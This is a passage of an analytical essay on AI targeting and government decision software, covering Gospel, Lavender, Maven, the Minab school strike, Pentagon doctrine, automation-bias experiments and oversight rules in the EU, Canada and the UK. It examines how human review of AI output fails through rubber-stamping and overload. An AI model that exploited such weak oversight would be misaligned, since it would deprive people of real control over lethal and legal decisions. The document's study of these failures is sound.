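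However, approval comes late in the process. An article in War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap", in which the software has already determined which options a commander sees. The commander can reject a bad proposal but cannot choose a better one that the software did not show.

A reviewer can also catch only the mistakes revealed by the evidence they see. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who reads the original intelligence might catch seven, while a reviewer who sees only a name and a score might catch one. In both cases, the military could truthfully report that a person had approved every strike.

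### The Gospel

In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* described an Israeli system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings to attack in Gaza. The magazine and its partner, the Hebrew-language site Local Call, interviewed seven anonymous current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the system could generate targets almost automatically, faster than had been possible before.

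Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. In the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the military reported bombing 2,687 targets in the first five days, or more than 500 a day.

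Some of the people interviewed said that quantity had become the aim. One told +972 Magazine that staff felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. *Everything is intentional*, by the campaign group BDS Movement, reproduces a passage in which a former officer likened the system to a "mass assassination factory" and said that it put quantity ahead of quality. If these accounts are right, the army first produced targets to weaken Hamas and then came to value the targets for themselves, which is an example of Merton's goal displacement.

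The Israeli air force had run out of targets in earlier Gaza operations, and in 2019 the military set up a unit to find more. Counting targets made sense while good ones were scarce, because a longer list probably meant better intelligence. Once software could fill the list quickly, its length was a much less reliable measure of the quality of the work.

The Israeli military presents speed as an advantage. It said on its website in November 2023 that the Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace by improving the intelligence. The system gives a recommendation to a human analyst, and the military's stated goal was for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. The military may have meant that the software should become as reliable as its analysts, but there would also be a complete match if analysts approved every recommendation. ICE's override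 rate similarly fell once its tool stopped recommending release.

### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), another investigation for +972 and Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe a second Israeli system, which marks people instead of buildings. As Fortune (2024) summarises their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many typical characteristics of a militant they shared. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the system listed as many as 37,000 of them. The data behind the system included some civil defence workers, which suggests that its target variable was wider than membership of an armed force.

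News organisations around the world repeated these figures, which all rest on the same six interviews. The Guardian's article is not independent confirmation, because Abraham had shared the officers' accounts with the paper. Fortune said it could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts.

The military disputed much of the story in April 2024.

| What the officers told Abraham | What the Israeli military replied |
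|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people whom forces may attack |
| Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man | Analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions |
| The army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases | The military does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one |
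| Early in the war, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Staff assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually |

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists, and a database that cross-references intelligence could also produce a score. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the results are only advisory. The military described what its rules require for reviews, while the officers described what they did, so both could be right if staff often skipped the required independent check. Computer logs of how long each review took might settle the matter, but the military has not published any.

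A 20-second check can still catch some mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 names are wrong and two of those 10 belong to women. An officer who checks only the person's sex will remove those two and approve the other eight wrong names.

The 10 per cent error rate came from a manual check of several hundred names early in the war, according to Abraham. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. But an error rate measured at one cut-off does not apply at a lower one. For example, if 90 per cent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people were militants, but only 70 per cent of the next 17,000 were, extending the list to all 37,000 would raise the number of wrongly marked people from 2,000 to 7,100, and the error rate from 10 to 19 per cent.

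One officer described this kind of extension, saying that on days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that superiors kept demanding more targets. If that was common practice, it is the best available evidence that the number of targets had become a goal. But it is one person's account of the first weeks of a war in which commanders wanted heavy bombing anyway.

The software's errors probably also mattered less than the number of bystanders commanders were prepared to kill. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, each to kill one person the software has marked. Ten of the marked people are civilians marked by mistake, and each strike also kills five bystanders, so the strikes kill 510 civilians. If the software had made no mistakes, the army would not have killed those 10 people or the 50 bystanders who died with them, but it would still have killed the other 450.

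The claim about permitted civilian deaths has better support than the claims about Lavender. In December 2024 the New York Times reported, from military records and its own interviews, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack but said it had kept to the law.

### Whether the software changed Israel's aims

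Israeli commanders changed their priorities openly and at once. On 9 October 2023, military spokesperson Daniel Hagari said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". According to +972 Magazine, a senior intelligence officer told subordinates that the goal was to kill as many Hamas operatives as possible. One source said that the number of civilian deaths allowed in an attack on a senior official had risen from dozens to hundreds.

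About half of the targets in the first five days were what the army calls power targets, such as residential towers, universities and government offices. Sources said the army bombed such buildings mainly to make civilians pressure Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said all the attacks had legitimate military targets. Whatever the purpose was, it predated the current software. The magazine traces the idea to Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, and the army had bombed four such buildings in Gaza in 2014.

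The software therefore cannot explain why Israel wanted to bomb more widely. It may have helped the army do so, since the number of power targets rose from nine in the 2021 operation to 1,329 in five days of the later war. But the two wars differed so much that nobody can say how far the number would have risen without the software. Separately, the officers' complaints about pressure for more targets suggest that staff tried to raise the count even when another target did little for the war.

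### Maven's 5,000 targets a day

The main American system, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise objects in drone footage. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after protests, and that the data company Palantir took its place. The system now combines information from drones, satellites, radar and written reports on one screen. By May 2025, more than 20,000 people in 35 military organisations were using it, according to Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*.

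The best-known figures for Maven's output come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives her estimate that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

These figures measure how many targets the system could process, and the military may reject a processed target or keep it on file. The Trump administration said American forces had struck 11,000 targets in Iran by 31 March 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The campaign began on 28 February, so this is about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven could have processed 160,000 targets in the same period. The supply of aircraft and munitions, or commanders' decisions, must have limited strikes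 more than the software's speed did.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps set itself the goal of being able to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour, according to a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In its exercises, about 20 people using Maven did work that had taken more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

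The corps's hourly figure was not a quota for strikes. It included decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one, so someone who correctly rejected every proposal would have met it. But counting decisions is easier than establishing whether they were good, so a unit under pressure could meet the figure with worse decisions. No official American goal for the number of strikes has become public.

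Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first, then came to rely on it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". He had little information about why it had flagged each target. This is a worrying way to review targets, although nobody has established how many of those he accepted were wrong.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

American forces struck more than 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war, according to Pentagon figures that Singh cites from the Financial Times. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. In earlier wars, planners often printed documents and waited hours or days for commanders to approve them.

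War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a widely cited figure for the campaign, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. This assumes that one person makes all the decisions, one after another, on the day of the strikes. If 20 officers shared the work, each would have almost 29 minutes per target. Armed forces also choose many targets long before a war starts. The number of strikes a day therefore doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target, though it is a reason to ask. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

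The administration publicised the total number of targets struck, which measures effort and not progress, as the count of sorties did in Vietnam.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Klare, the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible.

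Nobody has publicly established whether AI had any part in choosing the school. A former senior defence official told the Financial Times that the building may have been on military target lists for years, and that somebody should have flagged it before the strike. The Guardian's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* blames old intelligence, which still classed the building as a military facility after it had become a school. It also argues that early speculation focused on the wrong software, because the targeting system was Maven, not the chatbot Claude. But Maven had Claude built into it, so it remains unclear whether a language model handled the school's entry.

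If an outdated entry caused the strike, people had made the original mistake before the current software existed. The software could still have contributed by moving the entry up the list, or by setting a pace that left nobody time to look at recent images. Or it might have had no influence, because planners had already chosen the base and its surroundings. To decide between these possibilities, investigators would need to know when the school entered the final list, what the software showed about it and who approved it, but the Pentagon has released none of this information.

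### The April 2026 doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack, without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported on it in an article that The Straits Times published as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person starts each action. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

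The difference matters most when staff are overloaded. Suppose a system proposes 100 strikes and an officer has time to examine only 40. If every strike needs approval, the other 60 do not happen. If the officer only monitors the system and can stop a strike, those 60 go ahead unexamined.

In the revised document, the Pentagon also warned that forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, that commanders remain responsible for following the law, and that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". The revision added material on reducing civilian harm and called for clear ethical guidelines, but did not provide those guidelines. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its separate policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anthropic had already fallen out with the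 Pentagon because it insisted that people should make the final decision to use force.

The doctrine is good evidence that the Pentagon wants faster targeting and is prepared to reconsider the human role to get it. It sets no goal for the number of targets. Speed can be a sensible means to a military end, since an army that destroys a missile launcher before it fires may save its own soldiers and the civilians the missile would have hit.

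### Experiments on deferring to a machine

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries deferred to software in simulated military decisions. Participants tried to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some received advice from a computer program and others from a human analyst.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the program. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, though this levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' responses also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in themselves and whether the researchers had described the program as highly capable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to a new system could make them more likely to accept its mistakes. Manson's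 artillery targeter, who went from suspicion to routine acceptance, fits this pattern.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues raised the stakes of the imagined decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent after it, which is no better than chance.

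Participants did not know that the advice was random, and trusting it would have been sensible if the adviser had been good. They could not look at the images again, so the experiment is a fair model of a review that lasts a few seconds, but a poor model of an analyst with a full intelligence file. In Allegheny County, call screeners who could open a family's original records did not blindly follow wrong scores.

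No professional targeting staff took part in either experiment, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Professionals might be more careful, or they might defer more because a superior expects quick approvals. The experiments show that a person's approval is not necessarily an independent check, but they cannot be used to estimate how often Israeli or American officers err.

### The case that software spares civilians

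Supporters of these tools can point out that human analysts also make terrible mistakes. On 1 April 2018 an American drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes how a task force watched live footage of everyone who got into their pickup truck but mistook the woman and child for one adult man, an error that software, which does not get tired, might have avoided.

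Many of the Americans who worked on Maven hoped to save American lives and reduce harm to civilians, according to an interview with Manson republished by techyes. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm in war, that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. Some targeting experts suggest that software could compare target lists with public maps and alert a person to anything odd. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab. War on the Rocks proposes a program that generates legal, ethical and strategic objections to each target before a commander decides.

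These are mostly descriptions of what software could do, and the known figures for Maven's early accuracy are less encouraging. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. She reported in Bloomberg in 2024 that human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Later versions may be much better, but the Pentagon has published no comparable figures for them.

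A correct detection can also lead to a strike on the wrong people. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that the vehicle carried three farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. Maven had correctly detected the vehicle but could not identify the people in it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians.

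More accurate software could increase total civilian deaths. If it cut deaths per strike by 40 per cent but helped an air force carry out three times as many strikes, the total would rise by 80 per cent. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, a senior military technology official, said that computer vision was helping find threats and that forces had "certainly had more opportunities to target", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Those strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whom Airwars identified.

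### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars made the first public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after the United States introduced targeting AI. It published the results with The Intercept in November 2026, in Shabibi's article and in The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Manson had established that Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared the alleged American strikes it had recorded in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which the deaths per 100 strikes can be calculated.

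| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths came from the rise in deaths per strike.

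The rise in harm per strike could easily be chance. Only about nine of the first 64 strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians, and four more would have made the two periods look much the same. A single strike that kills many people can also change the death toll a lot. Airwars counts reported deaths, so closer attention from journalists and human rights groups after 2017 could have raised the later figures.

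The bigger problem is that President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, when he declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Before that, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes between the declaration and the end of 2017, almost four a month, so the surge had begun before Maven arrived. Airwars recorded more than six a month over the next two years, but the two groups count differently, and commanders may have taken time to use their new freedom fully.

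The looser rules alone could explain both the additional strikes and the higher death toll per strike. Maven could also have contributed to both, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that secrecy about which strikes used AI makes AI's role almost impossible to establish. The comparison weakens confident claims that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, because any such benefit was too small to show up in the totals. Harm could still have been worse without the software.

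A better comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that did not, under the same rules, in similar places and against similar targets. The US military told Airwars that it has no way of knowing whether it used AI in a particular strike, so it probably could not make this comparison even with its classified records.

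## Safeguards that have been tried

Governments rely on human review more than on any other safeguard, and researchers have tested it fairly thoroughly. The Israeli and American armed forces defend their targeting software by saying that a person approves every strike, and civilian governments say much the same about software that affects bail, benefits and child protection. Governments have also tried assessing and publishing their tools, designing measures that are harder to game, and checking results against the original goal.

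### Human review

A reviewer should keep the measure tied to the goal by noticing what the measure leaves out and overruling the software when the omission matters. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings that call for this kind of review and found three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Weakness, according to Green |
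|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | The European Union's data protection law | A token human step is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise the official's discretion | 14 | Manuals for bail scores and the Allegheny tool | People often override the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" review | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | No document defines "meaningful" precisely |

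Green argues that people mostly cannot do the job these documents give them. Police in London, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were right about three times as often as they really were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations of a program's output can make people trust wrong advice more. Part of the problem is that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

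The number of overrides is a poor guide to whether review works. European and British guidance on data protection suggests that if reviewers agree with the software too often, the decision counts as automated. ICE, by contrast, treated overrides as a sign of a bad tool. If a program gets 5 of every 100 yes-or-no decisions wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides those five. A reviewer who overrides 15 at random will look three times as independent, but will on average correct fewer than one mistake and create about 14 new ones.

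Green also objects that human review lets managers shift the blame. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that scores are useless if they never change a sentence, and that if they do, the court's worries about their accuracy and fairness still apply.

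Some of the evidence is more favourable to reviewers. Green himself mentions the Allegheny call screeners who resisted wrong scores, and reviewers in Colorado and Dane County also performed well compared with their tools. All of them had their own information about each case, but so did the mid-Atlantic bail judges, most of whom did worse than their tool. Green is probably right that agencies should not assume review works, but the evidence does not show that review never works.

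He does not want to remove people from these decisions either. One design he considers promising requires staff to record a provisional decision before they see the software's advice. Experiments suggest that this helps, though it adds work to every case.

Even a skilled reviewer can move decisions away from the official goal by pursuing a different one. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider employment offices where senior officials choose the software and caseworkers make the final decisions. They prove that officials can choose the wrong software if they ignore how caseworkers will change its advice, even when caseworkers are allowed to change only a small share of it.

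For example, an office might have 1,000 jobseekers and 100 training places, and a policy of giving half the places to women. If caseworkers may change 4 per cent of the software's recommendations, they can change 40. Moving a place from a woman to a man changes two recommendations, so they could move 20 places and cut the number for women from 50 to 30. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend explaining the policy's aims to caseworkers and defining their role clearly. This should help caseworkers who misunderstand the policy, but not those who oppose it, in the way that many ICE officers opposed release.

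### The European Union's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act goes further than most of the policies in Green's survey because it lists what a reviewer must be able to do. These requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that governments use for benefits, policing, migration and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

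Organisations that use a high-risk system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. When software identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police, border and immigration authorities where it would be disproportionate, although a mistaken match can do great harm in these settings.

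These duties have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready.

| Type of system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as decisions on benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys | From 2 August 2028 |
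| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

A public agency could run an existing tool until August 2030 without meeting the oversight duty, as long as it makes no significant change to the tool's design. This gives agencies a reason to describe changes as minor.

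Nobody yet knows whether the duty improves decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is effective. An inspector can see from the design that a system has a stop button, but to learn whether staff would press it at the right moment, the inspector would have to give staff cases with known errors and count how many they caught.

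The Act does not cover purely military software, for which armed forces write their own rules, such as the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine. Its definition of AI also leaves out programs that only carry out rules people wrote, so the Act would probably not cover income averaging like Robodebt's.

### Assessment and disclosure

Reviewers see one case at a time, so they may not notice that managers have changed the rule behind all of them. Canada tries to address this by making federal departments examine each tool as a whole. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it starts using a system. In principle, this makes officials explain what the tool is for while outsiders can still object.

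The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. The answers place a system in one of four impact levels. Systems at the top three levels need a Government of Canada peer review. At the top two, a person must make the final decision, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. The directive that requires the assessment also covers software that only supports an official's decision, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official sign off on the software's output.

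Departments were slow to comply at first. An early Research Money article, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cites a Globe and Mail finding that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. More followed, but nearly half of those published concern the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. That department may simply use more of these systems. To calculate a compliance rate, researchers would need a reliable count of the systems that should have an assessment.

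Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply (*SCITUS*, 2026), so it is too early to judge the new rules.

The United Kingdom asks for less. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies fill in a template describing what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff use the results. The government made these records mandatory for central departments in February 2024. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. As in Canada, the number of missing records is unknown.

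### Would disclosure reveal a changed rule?

Canadian departments must update an assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment when a system is significantly modified. These rules would probably work better for some kinds of change in the earlier cases than for others.

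| Change | Example | Likely result under the Canadian rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | ICE's tool stops recommending release | An update, because the tool no longer does the same thing |
| Target variable | A tax agency's model predicts total unpaid tax instead of wrongly claimed credits | Probably an update, but readers would notice only if the old and new versions both named the target |
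| Threshold | A court's tool recommends cash bail at a score of 4 instead of 5 | Possibly nothing, if officials consider it routine maintenance |

A small change in a threshold can affect thousands of people without moving a system to a different impact level. The department decides whether a change is significant, so a department that wants to hide a new policy has a reason to call the change insignificant. The directive also exempts national security systems.

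A British record could reveal all three changes if officials described the tool in enough detail and kept the record up to date. But someone who reads only the latest version would not know what the tool did before. Hausman has called for agencies to disclose such changes, and a simple way to do this would be a dated public list of every change to the target, thresholds and possible recommendations. It is still unclear whether Canadian or British officials reliably report these changes.

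### Measures that are harder to game

Disclosure can reveal a bad measure but does not provide a better one. Manheim suggests several ways to design measures that still track the goal when people are under pressure to meet them, though each has drawbacks.

| Proposal | How it should help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use several measures | Parts of the goal that nobody measured start to count | People may not know what to put first |
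| Choose measures or weights at random | Gaming any one measure pays less | The results can seem unfair |
| Withhold details | People cannot aim at a measure they don't know | People trust the system less, and secrets leak |
| Settle some details afterwards | Managers can discard measures that people have gamed | Feedback comes late, and managers can play favourites |
| Add human ratings | Colleagues can judge quality that numbers miss | Rating takes time and rewards flattery |
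| Set a pass mark | People have less reason to chase extreme scores | The pass mark can become the new target |

If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science and art don't count towards it. Even a crude measure of those subjects would give teachers some reason to keep teaching them. But adding measures doesn't help if the same way of gaming the rating raises them all. The two grades for organ procurement organisations have a similar weakness, since neither depends on who receives the organ.

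Checking one randomly chosen measure can make gaming unprofitable without the expense of checking them all. For example, a hospital might spend the equivalent of 3 points to fake good results on any one of five measures, hoping for a reward worth 10. If the regulator checks one measure, chosen at random after the year ends, the fake has a one-in-five chance of counting and earns only 2 points on average. A hospital that really improves on all five still earns the full 10, whichever measure is chosen. Averaging all five measures would give the same incentive, but the regulator would have to collect all five every year.

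Limits can backfire too. Manheim gives the example of maximum working hours for airline crews, which airlines began scheduling crews to reach. He recommends that designers imagine how people might game a measure before they introduce it, and review it regularly afterwards. Both steps take less effort than repairing a measure once budgets or careers depend on it.

These are mostly proposals supported by examples. The best evidence is for using several measures, which weakened surrogation in the experiments on managers.

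### Keeping rules secret or letting people contest them

Publishing a rule helps people challenge wrong decisions but also shows them how to get a better score. Hospitals adapted their treatment to the published heart-transplant rule, while the hamlet scores were hard to manipulate at the thresholds because the probability tables were secret.

Secrecy can also hide an agency's mistakes. Publishing the rules behind Robodebt and ICE's risk ratings would not have helped many people cheat. Someone wrongly accused of a debt needed to know about the income averaging to explain why the debt was wrong, and an immigrant cannot change the date they entered the country.

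The case for secrecy is strongest when people can easily change the facts that a rule uses. A taxpayer who knows exactly which deduction triggers an audit can claim slightly less and keep cheating. A court loses little by publishing the weights in a bail score, because defendants cannot erase old convictions. Manheim notes that secret rules tend to become known as people see who gets rewarded. Managers may also leak the details if their superiors judge them by the same results.

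A tax agency could publish its goal, its target variable and the types of information it uses, but withhold the exact triggers. It could show each person the facts that counted against them and let an independent auditor inspect the full rule. People could then correct wrong facts and argue about the policy. They would still have to trust the auditor to check that the software had applied the hidden triggers correctly.

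### Trials and random samples

Trials test a tool by its results, preferably ones the agency does not decide itself, such as hospital visits in the Colorado child-protection trial. Researchers have also run randomised trials in Dane County and Northampton County.

Green found no policy that required agencies to test how well staff and software work together before adopting a tool. He proposes running such tests first with laypeople, then with professionals on simulated cases. Under his proposal, an agency would also have to explain in writing why software suits the decision, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Since 2018 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar power to approve surveillance technology.

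This procedure would delay useful tools along with harmful ones. It also depends on honest information, which Australia's Cabinet did not receive when it considered Robodebt. Even a good trial's results can go out of date. Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits, and an agency that changes a cut-off after a trial is using a rule the trial did not test. Green therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use a tool, including whether they override it more often for one racial group.

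Random checks can find mistakes in cases that an automated tool would not select, as the IRS's random tax audits do. For example, a benefits agency might have 200,000 claims that its software rates low risk. If staff check 1,000 of them at random and find 30 overpayments, the software has probably missed about 6,000 in total (roughly 3,900 to 8,100, allowing for sampling error).

Random checks burden people whom nobody had reason to investigate. A random tax audit is a nuisance, but a random child-protection investigation could frighten a family, and no court could jail defendants at random to test a bail score. Armed forces could not choose strikes at random either, but they could ask a separate team to re-examine a random sample of proposed targets, including rejected ones, using the original intelligence and recent images. This would take analysts' time but require no extra strikes.
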